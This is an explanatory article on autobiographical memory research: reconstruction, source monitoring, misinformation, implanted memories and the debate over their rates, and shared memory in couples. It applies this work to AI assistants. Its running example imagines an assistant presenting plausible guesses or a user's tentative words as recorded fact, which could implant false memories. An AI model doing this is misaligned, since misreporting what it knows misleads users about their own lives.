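# AI assistants and what users remember of their own lives

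## How do people remember their own lives?

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of their own life. It includes particular events, such as a wedding or a car crash, and general facts, such as having hated school. People have long relied on diaries, photographs and relatives to help them remember. Many now also ask AI assistants about their own past, and these assistants can keep notes and searchable logs of what users tell them.

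Suppose a woman considering a job offer in another city asks her AI assistant why she turned down a similar job in Leeds three years ago. The assistant replies that her father had just gone into hospital, that she rang the employer from the hospital car park, and that she felt relieved afterwards. She remembers that her father was ill that spring, but she doesn't remember the call or the relief, though both sound like her. She may have told the assistant all of this, or she may have told it half and it plausibly guessed the rest, and she can't tell which from her own memory.

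If the assistant gave her the wrong year for a general election, she would sooner or later come across the right one in a newspaper or hear it from another person, and she would have been wrong only about the year. But she and whoever picked up may be the only witnesses to the phone call. Her memory is therefore the main check on the assistant's answer about the call, and the answer can change that memory.

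People could check a memory against an old email or a phone bill, but they seldom do. Zhang et al. (2023) describe earlier research in which people mostly reported checking a memory by asking someone else or thinking harder about the event, and less often by looking for physical evidence. In *People consider reliability and cost when verifying their autobiographical memories*, Wade, Nash and Garry (2014) found that the effort a method required influenced people's choice significantly more than its reliability did. They suspect that this preference for information that is easy to get is behind many everyday memory errors. Their study did not cover AI assistants, but because asking one takes only a few seconds of typing, people will probably rely on assistants more than their reliability warrants.

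### Remembering as construction

*Memory construction* (Conway and Howe, 2022) recounts how the French psychologist Théodule Ribot wondered in the nineteenth century how he could recall an hours-long visit to a château in minutes. The only answer seemed to be that memory samples the episode and builds something shorter from the samples. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett later had people read an unfamiliar folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it out from memory repeatedly over long delays. Their versions drifted towards what made sense in their own culture. Bartlett concluded in 1932 that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction", built from a general attitude to the past and a few outstanding details.

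For decades nobody managed to repeat Bartlett's result. Bergman and Roediger (1999) did so in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing people's memory of a story after 15 minutes, a week and six months. Over time, people forgot more of the story, and a growing share of what they recalled was distorted. At the long delays, they also added statements that were not in the story.

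Textbooks often take Bartlett to have shown that memory is always unreliable. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that his data never supported this, even though he sometimes wrote as if they did. One of his participants could still recall two proper names from a folk tale ten years later. He also chose exotic material because he expected it to change in the retelling, and he was testing memory for a story, not for events in the participants' own lives. This leaves a more modest claim, that people build their memories at the time of remembering, often correctly.

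The best-known version of this idea for autobiographical memory is the self-memory system. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000), in *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, describe memories as "transitory mental constructions" that a person assembles from stored knowledge under the control of current goals. This knowledge has three levels, from broadest to most specific. Lifetime periods are long stretches such as graduate school or the early years of a marriage. General events are repeated or share a theme, such as driving to class in the mornings. Episodic details are fragments of experience, often visual, that cover seconds, minutes or hours. Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004), in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, added a level at the top, a schema of how a whole life is supposed to go in one's culture. They think most episodic details vanish fairly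 quickly, and that those that last are mainly the ones that mattered to some goal.

Remembering works by cues. In an example from *Remembering, imagining, false memories & personal meanings* (Conway and Loveday, 2015), the period "working at university X" brings up the general event "departmental talks", which in turn brings up particular talks. The person uses whatever comes up as the next cue and repeats the process until a stable pattern of activation forms, which is the memory for the time being. The assistant's reply about Leeds is also a cue, and an unusually detailed one. It supplies a hospital, a car park and a feeling before the woman's own search has made any progress.

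Goals shape what people remember because memory has to meet two demands. Conway and his co-authors call them correspondence, meaning fidelity to what happened, and coherence, meaning fit with the rest of what a person believes about themselves. Someone who has just locked the front door needs correspondence, or they will keep going back to check. Over years coherence matters more, and memories that support the current self are favoured, while those that undermine it may be distorted or blocked. Conway and Loveday describe a man with a fond, vivid memory of being about four and upset while his father was on the phone to his mother, who had just given birth to his brother. His father distracted him by asking who was the first man on the moon. Decades later he realised that his brother was born in 1968, a year before anyone had landed there, so the conversation could not have happened as he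 remembered it, although the memory still fitted his view of his father as caring.

Conway and Loveday also say that all memories are to some degree false. This is true in their sense, because every memory compresses the event and fills in details automatically. Conway and Howe give the example of someone who remembers making a clever reply in a job interview but only infers that the interviewers were wearing clothes. But if every memory is false, the word no longer distinguishes the memories that do damage. A more useful definition of a false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened in a clearly different way. This definition excludes the interviewers' clothes but includes the moon question, even though the father and the brother were real.

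Most of this research concerns single events. *Unique and Repeated Events in Autobiographical Memory* (Markostamou et al., 2026) reports that psychologists know very little about memories of repeated or general events, though these are common. This gap matters because many of the questions users might ask an assistant are general, such as "Was I happy in that job?"

### What people use it for

How much accuracy matters depends on what the memory is for. Researchers usually name three functions: identity (feeling like the same person over time), social bonds (having experiences to share), and guiding decisions. Bluck, Alea and colleagues (2005), in *A Tale of Three Functions*, wrote a 28-item questionnaire on these functions. It asked students how often they think or talk about their past for reasons such as learning from a mistake, seeing how they have changed, or getting closer to someone.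 The answers did not fall neatly into three groups. A forced three-group solution explained 44% of the variance, eight items belonged to no group, and the first group was a "hodgepodge". Bluck and Alea (2011), in *Crafting the TALE*, found that a three-group structure held with 306 people after they cut the list to 15 items. The functions are therefore a useful way to sort what people report, but they overlap. The woman with the job offer is using her past to make a decision, but an answer that describes her as someone who puts family first also bears on who she thinks she is.

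### Recollection and belief

"I remember" can refer to recollection or belief. Recollection is the experience of remembering an event, with images and a sense of being there again. Belief is accepting that the event happened, with or without that experience. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* gives the example of a first birthday party, which most people believe they had but do not recollect. People usually believe that the events they recollect happened, and find the events they believe in plausible.

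The exceptions are nonbelieved memories, vivid recollections of events that the person no longer thinks took place. The psychologist Jean Piaget could picture his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when he was a small child, even after he learned that she had made the story up. Such cases were considered rare oddities until *Nonbelieved Memories* (Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey, 2010) found that about 20% of a large sample reported at least one. These memories scored much like believed memories on visual detail and the feeling of reliving the event. They were less connected to other memories and mattered less to the person, according to the review *On the Existence and Implications of Nonbelieved Memories* (Otgaar, Mazzoni and Scoboria).

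A later study asked people for events from a given period without mentioning disbelief, and found that only 3% to 6% of the events were nonbelieved. Otgaar and colleagues suggest that people in memory studies offer the sort of memory they think the experimenter wants. That may explain part of the difference, but the earlier figure is also a share of people, while this one is a share of events.

People most often stop believing a memory because of what someone else tells them, ahead of reasons such as the event coming to seem implausible or a photograph turning up. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) used doctored video clips to give people false memories of having performed certain actions, then revealed that the clips were doctored. Belief in the actions fell further than recollection of them did. Otgaar and colleagues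 describe a follow-up in which researchers cast doubt on actions that people really had performed, with much the same result. Other people can therefore lead someone to stop believing in an event, whether true or false, that they still picture happening. An AI assistant that wrongly denied an episode in a user's life might well have the same effect.

*Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* reports four experiments by Burnell, Nash and colleagues. People rated memories they no longer believed as serving both helpful and harmful functions, much as genuine memories do, and how far they believed a memory was only weakly related to those ratings. Otgaar and colleagues had earlier thought it logical that a memory would lose its influence once belief had gone. The experiments recorded people's own judgements of what their memories do for them and did not observe their behaviour,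 but they still give some reason to doubt that a correction undoes all of a memory's effects.

The distinction between recollection and belief also matters for reading the research. *Unringing the bell* notes that most schemes for coding false memories require both, but participants sometimes say they remember something when they only believe it. The systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* cites a study in which two-thirds of the participants seemed to claim that they remembered nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Closer questioning showed that in 80% of these cases they meant only that they believed in it.

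### Where a memory seems to come from

Piaget's picture of the kidnapping came from a story that he had heard, and yet it felt like something he had seen. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye took up the problem in 1981 under the name of reality monitoring, the business of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a wider framework, which also covers eyewitness testimony, the slipping of fiction into fact, and cryptomnesia (taking someone else's idea for one's own). Source monitoring is the judgement, often quick and unnoticed, of where a remembered detail came from. It goes roughly like this:

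1. Something comes to mind. It carries no label or tag to mark it as seen, heard, read or imagined, so the person has to infer the source.
2. The person registers what the memory is like: its colours and sounds, its place and time, its emotion, and any trace of the mental work that went into it.
3. They weigh these features against what each kind of source usually leaves behind. On average, perceived events come back with more sensory and contextual detail, and imagined ones with more trace of the thinking that produced them. To borrow an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a news story that comes back with sound and no pictures probably came from the radio.
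4. General knowledge helps out. People may pick whichever source best suits the content, as when they decide that they must have read a left-wing claim in a left-wing newspaper. *Source memory for advertisements*, which gives this example, adds that such guesses do well while the world conforms to expectation and go wrong when it does not.

These judgments rest on averages and likelihoods, so the errors are fairly predictable. People can mistake a vividly imagined scene for a perceived one because it has the same sensory detail. A detail that comes to mind easily bears little trace of the mental work that would have marked it as imagined, and if it is also plausible, nothing prompts the person to check it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) points to evidence that people also find it harder to say who produced what when their own material resembles someone else's.

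In *On Memory*, the neurologist Oliver Sacks gives an unusually full account of remembering an event he did not see. His memoir of his boyhood describes two bombs that fell near the family's London home in the winter of 1940–41. One landed next door and did not explode. The other, an incendiary, burned white-hot behind the house while his father worked a stirrup pump and his brothers carried pails of water. A few months after the memoir came out, his brother Michael confirmed his memory of the first bomb but said of the second, "You never saw it. You weren't there." Both boys had been away at boarding school. Their older brother David had described the fire in a letter that enthralled Oliver.

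The steps above partly explain the mistake. David's letter was dramatic, so the boy who read it imagined the scene with heat, noise and colour. He could set it in a garden he knew, with his own father and brothers. The content was plausible, since London was under bombardment and another bomb really had driven him out of the house in his pyjamas. Any sense that he had imagined the scene from a letter could have faded over more than fifty years. Sacks later looked for a difference between the two memories. In the first, he could feel himself shivering and craning his neck to see the adults' faces. He tried to persuade himself that the second had some other quality, but could not. He accepted that he had not been there, yet the fire still seemed as real and as much his own as before, which makes it a nonbelieved memory as well. The correction rests on Michael's memory, and Sacks does not produce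 the letter.

The reply about Leeds could have the same effect. The woman reads "hospital car park" and pictures one, most likely the real one, since her father really was in hospital. Months later a friend asks why she never took that job, and the picture comes to mind at once, perhaps with rain on the windscreen that no message mentioned. She says she remembers making the call from there. The assistant's message should offer fewer cues for source monitoring than David's letter did, because it is about her and may repeat phrases she typed herself, whereas the letter was about David and in his words. This is a prediction from the framework, and *The AI Memory Gap* notes that researchers still know little about source memory for what people and AI produce together.

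## How easily does an outside account change or create a memory?

The assistant's reply about Leeds could be wrong about a detail or about the whole episode. The woman may have rung the employer from her kitchen, in which case only the hospital car park is false, or she may have turned the job down by email and never rung. Psychologists have studied altered details and invented events with different methods, and an altered detail is much easier to plant.

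### Altered details

Post-event information is anything a person learns about an event after it is over. When misleading post-event information makes a person's memory less accurate, this is called the misinformation effect. In experiments on it, people usually witness an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which participants watch a filmed burglary and then read a witness account where the burglar takes jewellery instead of money.

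Experiments that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978 became a model for later studies. In one, 195 students watched slides of a red Datsun reaching an intersection, turning and knocking down a pedestrian. Half of them saw a stop sign at the intersection and half saw a yield (give way) sign. They then answered a list of questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign. For some students, this question mentioned the wrong sign. Twenty minutes later, they had to pick the slide they had seen from a pair. Of the students whose question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one. Guessing would have produced about 50%.

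Loftus took this to mean that the new information had become part of the memory. In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza replied that the result was possible without any change to the original memory. Suppose 100 students saw the stop sign and 50 remember it. With no misleading question, those 50 answer correctly and about half of the others guess right, which gives 75%. If the question mentions a yield sign, the 50 who don't remember the stop sign choose "yield" because they remember reading it. If nine of the students who do remember the stop sign decide that the experimenter must know better, accuracy drops to 41%. These numbers were chosen to match the 1978 result, but they produce it without any change to anyone's memory of the stop sign.

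McCloskey and Zaragoza devised a test that left out the misleading item. Their participants saw slides of a theft in which a maintenance man had a hammer, and some then read an account that called it a screwdriver. On the usual test, with hammer and screwdriver as the choices, 37% of the misled participants chose correctly, against 72% of the others. On the modified test, the choices were hammer and wrench. If reading "screwdriver" had damaged the memory of the hammer, more of the misled participants would have had to guess, and they should have scored lower than the others. Over six experiments, they scored nearly as well as the others, 72% against 75%.

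This objection was strong but not decisive. The modified test cannot detect whether people come to think they saw a screwdriver, because a screwdriver is not among the possible answers. In 1990 Stephen Lindsay told participants before the test that the account they had read contained no correct answers, so they had no reason to rely on it. When the slides and the account were hard to tell apart in memory, participants still reported some details from the account as things they had seen, a failure of source monitoring like the one Sacks described. A 1994 review pooled 44 experiments that used the modified test and found a small but reliable loss of accuracy among misled people.

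Misled people fill gaps, defer to the experimenter and mistake what they read for what they saw, and some also find the original detail harder to retrieve. Nobody has shown that misinformation erases a memory, and it is hard to see how an experiment could, since a memory that someone fails to retrieve may come back later with a better cue. Whether the original memory survives makes little difference to what the woman with the job offer tells her friend, but it would matter if she later found the phone bill, which could bring back a memory that is still there.

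People resist misinformation best when they notice that it conflicts with what they remember, which Loftus and her colleagues called discrepancy detection. They proposed that a memory is more likely to change when the person does not notice the conflict immediately. Slow reading seems to help, though few people read chat replies that carefully. In 1986, James Tousignant, David Hall and Loftus found that people who read a misleading account slowly, by habit or on instruction, were less likely to accept its errors.

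To notice a clash, people also need a memory to compare the account with. In the 1978 experiments, misleading information reduced accuracy more when it came just before a delayed test than when it came straight after the slides. One explanation, which Otgaar and colleagues set out, is fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store an event both as exact details, such as the red of a robber's jacket, and as gist, such as that someone robbed a bank. The exact details fade faster, so people come to depend more on gist. After three years the woman may remember only the gist, that she turned down a job while her father was ill, and the car park is consistent with that gist. People are also more likely to ask an assistant about the parts of their past they remember badly, where they are least able to catch a mistake. Some users are at even greater risk, as Leo, Bruno and Proietti (2025) report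 in *Remembering what did not happen* that false memories increase with ageing, cognitive impairment and dementia.

An outside account can remove details as well as add them. Otgaar and colleagues describe experiments in which adults watched a video of a child's kidnapping and were then given suggestions that parts of it had not happened. A single suggestion had no effect, but after repeated suggestions the participants left out details. They may have stopped believing in those details, or stopped mentioning them, without forgetting them. An assistant whose notes wrongly record that a user never lived in Leeds can easily repeat that denial every time the subject comes up.

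### Details from other people and from one's own guesses

Misinformation often comes from another witness. Memory conformity is the tendency of one person's account of an event to become more like another's. In 2001 Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman had pairs of people look at pictures of household scenes and take turns recalling what was in them. One member of each pair was secretly working for the experimenters and mentioned objects that were not in the scenes. When the real participants later recalled the scenes alone, they included some of these objects. They did so more often when they had seen the scene for 15 seconds than for 60, and more often when they would expect the object in that scene, such as a toaster in a kitchen.

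In a 2003 experiment by Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan, pairs of people watched what they thought was the same film of a girl visiting an office. The two versions were shot from different angles, so each person had true details to tell the other, but only one version showed the girl taking money from a wallet. After discussing the film, each person took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the film, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner. Among those who had discussed it but had not seen the theft, 60% said the girl was guilty. The rates were about the same for younger and older adults.

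Accepting another witness's account can be reasonable. People who know they looked away for a moment have reason to trust someone who didn't, and the girl really had taken the money. It becomes a problem if they later forget which details they saw themselves. The other witness doesn't have to be present, either. In a variant that Otgaar and colleagues describe, participants only receive a report of what another witness said, and this too can lead them to report things they never saw. An assistant's message is closer to that variant than to a conversation between two witnesses, except that the assistant witnessed nothing.

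People can also mislead themselves if someone pushes them to guess. In forced confabulation experiments, an interviewer asks about something that did not happen and insists on an answer. In a well-known 2001 study by Zaragoza and her colleagues, participants watched a film clip and then had to answer questions such as where a character was bleeding after a fall, though the clip had shown no blood. Many protested that they did not know, then made something up. The interviewer told them that some of these answers were correct and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants falsely remembered some of what they had invented. These false memories were more common, and participants were more confident in them, when the interviewer had confirmed the answer. Participants were also more likely to bring up the confirmed answers unprompted a month or two later.

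This could easily happen with an assistant. Suppose that three years ago the woman mentioned turning down the job, and the assistant asked how she had felt after the call. She couldn't really say, so she typed "relieved, I suppose". The assistant saved a note that she had felt relieved, leaving out the "I suppose". When she asks about it again, the assistant presents the note as a fact. Her own guess would then seem to be confirmed by a record, in words close to hers. No experiment mentioned here tested that sequence with an assistant, but each step resembles one that Zaragoza's group tested.

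### Whole events

Memory implantation means leading a person by suggestion to remember a whole event that did not happen. Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the best-known demonstration in 1995, when psychologists were arguing about whether therapists could create memories of childhood abuse in their patients. Their 24 participants each read four short stories about their childhood, which they believed had all come from an older relative. Three were true, but the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five and an elderly woman helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered and then discussed the stories in two interviews. By the end, six of them (25%) reported remembering all or part of the invented event.

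Six people are a small basis for a body of research. In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. They asked each participant's relative where the family used to shop and who usually went along, and worked the answers into the story. One participant read that at five years old they had gone with their mother to Dunnes Stores in Charleville, run ahead to the sweets aisle and found themselves alone. The researchers coded 15% of participants as having a full or partial memory at the first, written stage, 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second, one to two weeks later. Murphy and colleagues think the increase may be because the interviewers had encouraged people to keep thinking and imagining.

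In one transcript, for example, a participant said in the first interview that she remembered nothing. In the second she had "snapshots of it in my head": running downstairs into a Penneys clothes shop, and a kind old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. She remarked that it was odd to remember the skirt. She could not remember finding her mother again but said she obviously must have.

Research groups have counted such cases differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. For *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) collected transcripts of 423 reports from eight published studies. Participants in those studies had heard about invented events, such as a hot air balloon ride, trouble with a teacher or a spilled punch bowl at a wedding. New raters scored every transcript on the same scales.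 A report counted as a partial false memory if it showed at least moderate acceptance that the event had happened, some mental imagery and some detail beyond what the researchers had supplied. A full false memory needed moderate imagery and detail, and a "robust" one also needed a high level of acceptance. Even a vivid report did not count if the participant said at the end that they had no memory of the event.

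On this scheme, 30.4% of the reports were false memories: 8.5% partial, 10.8% full and 11.1% robust. Another 23% showed some acceptance of the event but too little else to count as a memory. About 36% showed neither memory nor acceptance. The false memory rate rose to 46.1% when researchers included details about the participant's own life in the suggestion, had the participant imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it.

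Using a common coding scheme can also bring an outlying result closer to those of other studies. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of their participants had formed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. Other researchers recoded the same data with schemes that separate memories from mere beliefs and got 26% to 30%, according to *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025).

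An assistant's reply meets some of the conditions behind the 46.1% figure. It is usually text, and it may contain many details about the user's own life. But users normally aren't doing guided imagery exercises or being interviewed repeatedly about an event they can't recall. The figure is a warning about which conditions matter, but it doesn't estimate the share of users who will remember whatever an assistant makes up.

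### Photographs and written stories

In 2002 Kimberley Wade and her colleagues pasted childhood pictures of 20 students into a photograph of a hot air balloon, and half of the students came to report something about a ride they had never taken. When Maryanne Garry and Wade compared a doctored photograph with a written story in 2005, the story produced more false memories. They thought this was because a photograph fixes what the scene looked like, while a story leaves readers to imagine it. Details that people supply from their own lives feel familiar, and people can easily mistake that familiarity for memory.

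Later studies changed the material in other ways. Wade, Garry and two colleagues gave every participant a photograph and a story, and varied the order. Lindsay's group used a written story about putting toy slime in a teacher's desk, and also gave some participants a genuine class photograph from that year. Sarah Desjardins and Alan Scoboria used a similar slime story, with or without details relevant to the participant. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* brings their results together. In the table, the middle column counts any false recollection, including vague images and speculation, and the last column gives each study's stricter count where there was one. The studies differed in how strictly they counted, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

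| Study | What participants received | Any false recollection | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wade's group, 2002 | Doctored balloon photograph | 50% | 20% |
| Garry and Wade | Doctored balloon photograph | 50% | 29% |
| Garry and Wade | Written balloon story | 82% | 41% |
| Wade, Garry and colleagues | Both, photograph first | 41% | 10% |
| Wade, Garry and colleagues | Both, story first | 67% | 23% |
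| Lindsay's group | Written slime story | 46% | 23% |
| Lindsay's group | Written slime story and real class photograph | 78% | 65% |
| Desjardins and Scoboria | Written slime story without self-relevant details | 36% | – |
| Desjardins and Scoboria | Written slime story with self-relevant details | 68% | – |

The advantage of stories over photographs rests on small numbers. Garry and Wade had 44 participants, so on the stricter count the two conditions differ by only two or three people. The order experiment points the same way, though, since false memories were more common when people read the story before the photograph had shown them what to imagine. There is little here to suggest that an assistant is safe because it only supplies text. (AI-edited images of real photographs are a separate case, for the section on experiments with AI.)

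The result for the class photograph is the most worrying in the table. The photograph was real and did not show the invented event, but it probably helped people picture the classroom and the teacher, and so add real memories to the story. An assistant with access to a user's messages and photo library can surround a false claim with true details in the same way. If the woman's assistant shows her the address of the actual hospital and the date of her father's admission next to the invented phone call, those correct details will make the call easier to imagine.

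People are also more likely to form a false memory of an event if it is plausible. In two experiments by Kathy Pezdek and her colleagues, 15% of participants falsely recalled having been lost in a mall, and none recalled having had an enema. Plausibility may not have this effect for events that supposedly happened more than once. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports a recent study in which highly plausible events produced many more false beliefs, but only when researchers led participants to think that the event had happened just once. An assistant's errors are likely to be plausible, because a good guess about someone's life fits the rest of that life even when it is wrong.

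### Changing belief without a full story

Most implantation studies put heavy pressure on participants, but false feedback studies use much less. Participants answer questions about their childhood and are then told, supposedly by a computer program or a therapist, that they probably had a certain experience. Many of these experiences involve food, such as loving asparagus as a child or getting sick after eating egg salad. An assistant does something similar when it infers something about a user's past from their other answers and presents the guess as likely.

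*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* covers 20 sets of results of this sort. The feedback reliably raised people's confidence that the event had happened, typically by one to three points on an eight-point scale. In most studies the average was still on the doubtful side of the scale, so it may be more accurate to say that people became less sure it hadn't happened. Reports of actually remembering the event varied a good deal. In one study, researchers suggested to students that they had once been sick after eating peach yoghurt. Of those who received personalised feedback, 19% said they remembered it, compared with 2% of those who did not. General feedback had no significant effect.

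Even so, belief alone may affect what people do. Some of the food experiments slightly changed how much participants ate in the laboratory, and Murphy and colleagues cite work in which believing in a childhood food experience changed people's eating intentions whether or not they also remembered it. Even if the woman doesn't picture the hospital car park, accepting that she felt relieved to have turned down Leeds could count against the new job.

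### The dispute over the rates

*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* is the main paper arguing that researchers have overstated how easy it is to implant false memories. Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews reviewed 22 sets of implantation results and examined what counted as remembering in each. On average, 47% of participants had some sort of false recollection, however vague. That fell to 25% when Brewin and Andrews excluded images that participants did not take to be memories, and to about 15% when they also required some evidence that people were confident in the memory. They think the true figure may be lower still.

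Some of the false memories that researchers report may not be false memories. In one experiment with the wedding punch bowl, people whose false memories the researchers rated as "clear" rated their own confidence at an average of 2.6 out of 5. Guided imagery raises the rates that researchers report, from an average of 27% in studies without it to 46% in studies with it, but participants' own ratings of belief and memory were no higher in the studies that used it. If people describe a scene because an interviewer has just asked them to imagine it, a coder reading the transcript could mistake the description for a memory. Relatives can also be wrong about what happened, so some of the "false" events may be real.

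Murphy and colleagues tested some of this in the Irish replication by asking participants at the end whether they remembered being lost. Only 14% said yes, compared with the 35% that the coders had counted. A further 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. When the researchers then revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% of participants correctly picked the shopping trip.

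Of the 105 people who showed no memory of the event in their first written answers, nine (about 9%) said by the end that they remembered it. This is perhaps the cleanest evidence in the study that the procedure itself created memories, because it leaves out anyone who arrived with something to report. The 52% is harder to interpret, because it is reasonable to believe a trusted relative who says that you got lost when you were five, and the study had no comparison group to show how many people would have believed it anyway. Getting lost is also common. The researchers had to turn away another 63 people because their relatives thought that they might once have got lost in a shopping centre.

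Murphy and colleagues put the transcripts online, so critics could read what people had actually said. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin broke the invented story into six core details, such as being about five, crying, and being helped by an older woman, and checked which of these the 43 people with coded false memories had recalled. The average was 1.47, according to Szojka and colleagues. Although the story is about being lost, 20% of the people with "full" memories and 58% of those with "partial" ones did not explicitly recall being lost. About half of them described something that may really have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. After removing these people and requiring more of the core details, the critics found a false-memory rate of 4%, or five people.

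Some of the transcripts strongly support the critics. In *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin's own account of the work in Scientific American, one participant says, "My memory is completely different than the other [suggested] memory." It is hard to see why that person should count as having a false memory of the suggested event. They compared the story with their own past and found that it did not match, which is what one would want people to do.

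But 4% is probably too low. Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025) replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that because memory is reconstructive, a false memory should be expected to contain pieces of true ones. The critics' own earlier review quotes a similar view from Ira Hyman, whose experiments used the punch bowl, that people combine a suggestion with what they already know about themselves. The stricter rule, which excludes anyone who has had a similar real experience, might well exclude Sacks, because he really had lived through another bomb that winter. Yet his memory of the fire is about as convincing a false memory as anyone has described.

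Neither side's coding is very reliable. Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was as low as 0.60 in the replication and 0.49 in the reanalysis. On the standard measure they cite, 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is a common target. They also note that better agreement wouldn't show that the coders are measuring the right thing. Researchers would still have to decide whether a person can have a false memory of an event they don't think they remember.

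Much of the disagreement is over whether to count partial memories. Scoboria and colleagues found that 91% of the people in their full and robust groups had plainly said that they remembered the event, compared with 36% in the partial group. The full and robust groups had also rated their experience as much more like remembering. Without the partial cases, the pooled rate falls from 30% to about 22%, which is not far from Brewin and Andrews's 15% or the 14% in Ireland who said that they remembered. A fair reading is that, under strong suggestion, about one person in seven came to say that they remembered an invented childhood event, and many more came to believe in it. *Still Lost in the Mall* adds that even a low rate can matter in practice. That seems right for assistants, given how many people use them, but a rate from one setting can't simply be multiplied by the number of users in another.

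Szojka and colleagues list the conditions that the shopping mall procedure relies on: a ready-made story with a beginning and an end, the word of a relative who was supposedly there, true stories placed before the false one, repeated attempts to recall, and nothing at stake that would make anyone suspicious. They were writing about allegations of child abuse, where they think laboratory rates exaggerate the risk. An assistant can reproduce many of the procedure's conditions. It tells coherent stories and is often right about the user, who has little reason to suspect a trick when asking about last spring. It wasn't there, but it may seem to have something better than a relative's word, a record of what the user said at the time. It mostly lacks an interviewer who asks the user to think harder because the memory might come back.

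When the supposed event took place also matters. Nearly all of these experiments used childhood events, and people expect gaps in their childhood memories. In one balloon experiment, 38% of participants reported some recollection when the supposed ride took place at age two, and only 19% when it took place at age ten. An adult who hears about an unfamiliar event from three years ago has a better reason to doubt it, because they would expect to remember it. This protects people fairly well against an invented wedding or car crash, but much less against a two-minute phone call in a bad spring, which the woman could easily have made and forgotten.

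## What happens to memory when something else keeps the record?

If the woman can't say where she rang from, one reason may be that she told the assistant at the time and didn't need to think about it again. People often let someone or something else do their remembering. Some psychologists have studied couples and colleagues who rely on each other for this, and others have studied people who rely on notes, files and photographs. An assistant resembles both, because it stores text like a file and answers questions like a person.

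### Sharing memory with another person

Transactive memory is a shared system in which each member relies on others to know certain things and remembers who knows what. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s. In one of his examples, someone who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a blackout by asking a partner who does.

Wegner later compared such groups to linked computers and described three processes they depend on. Directory updating is learning who knows what. Information allocation is deciding who will remember a new item. Retrieval coordination is planning how to find an item from what one knows about the others. People first guess what a stranger knows from stereotypes, but they have better evidence about a partner. Whoever agrees to pay the bills becomes the person to ask about money, and people also defer to whoever heard about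 something first, spent longest on it or heard the latest news.

*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) reports a laboratory experiment with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their partner and others with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, such as "Yeasts reproduce by budding", and tried to remember an underlined word or phrase in each. The items came from seven categories, including science, alcohol and television. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which categories and gave the other pairs no such instruction. Afterwards each person worked alone to write down what they remembered, and the researchers counted every item that at least one member of the pair had recalled.

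Without assigned categories, couples recalled 31.4 items and pairs of strangers 27.6. With assigned categories, the strangers recalled 30.1 but the couples only 23.8. Wegner and his colleagues think that the couples already had an unspoken division of labour, which the assigned one disrupted. The couples' advantage without assigned categories was small and only just significant on a one-sided test, so their poor recall with assigned categories is better evidence for a shared system.

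### When remembering together helps

In most experiments on joint remembering, people recall less as a group than the same number of people recall separately, once researchers pool the separate answers and remove duplicates. This is called collaborative inhibition. One explanation, which *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* traces to a 1997 paper, is that each person has their own way of searching memory, and hearing someone else's answers in a different order disrupts it.

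These experiments typically use strangers and material that means little to them. Barnier, Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples*, visited 39 couples aged 68 to 90, married for an average of 49 years. Husband and wife first worked in separate rooms, then together a week later.

| Task | Spouses apart, answers pooled | Spouses together |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, first attempt | 13.8 | 11.9 |
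| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Countries in Europe | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Names of mutual friends | 30.9 | 47.6 |

The couples showed the usual loss from recalling together on their first attempt at the word list, but it had disappeared by the fourth. They did far better together at naming mutual friends. Some of that gain may come from the design. For the countries and the friends, each spouse had two minutes alone but four minutes as a couple, so both had longer to think. They had also answered the same two questions a week earlier. These factors wouldn't easily explain why the gain was so much larger for friends than for countries, although most people probably run out of countries sooner.

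Two years later the researchers went back to 32 of the couples and found much the same pattern. On most of the tasks, couples who had gained more from working together the first time tended to do so again. The gain was unrelated to how intimate the couples felt or how long they had been married. How they organised the search did seem to matter, at least when they were recalling friends. One couple agreed, "Let's start with my work people and then we'll do yours." *Memory and ageing*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence in Cognition and its Disorders, describes related work by Celia Harris and her colleagues, in which couples did better when they gave each other cues and repeated what the other had said, and worse when they corrected each other or disagreed.

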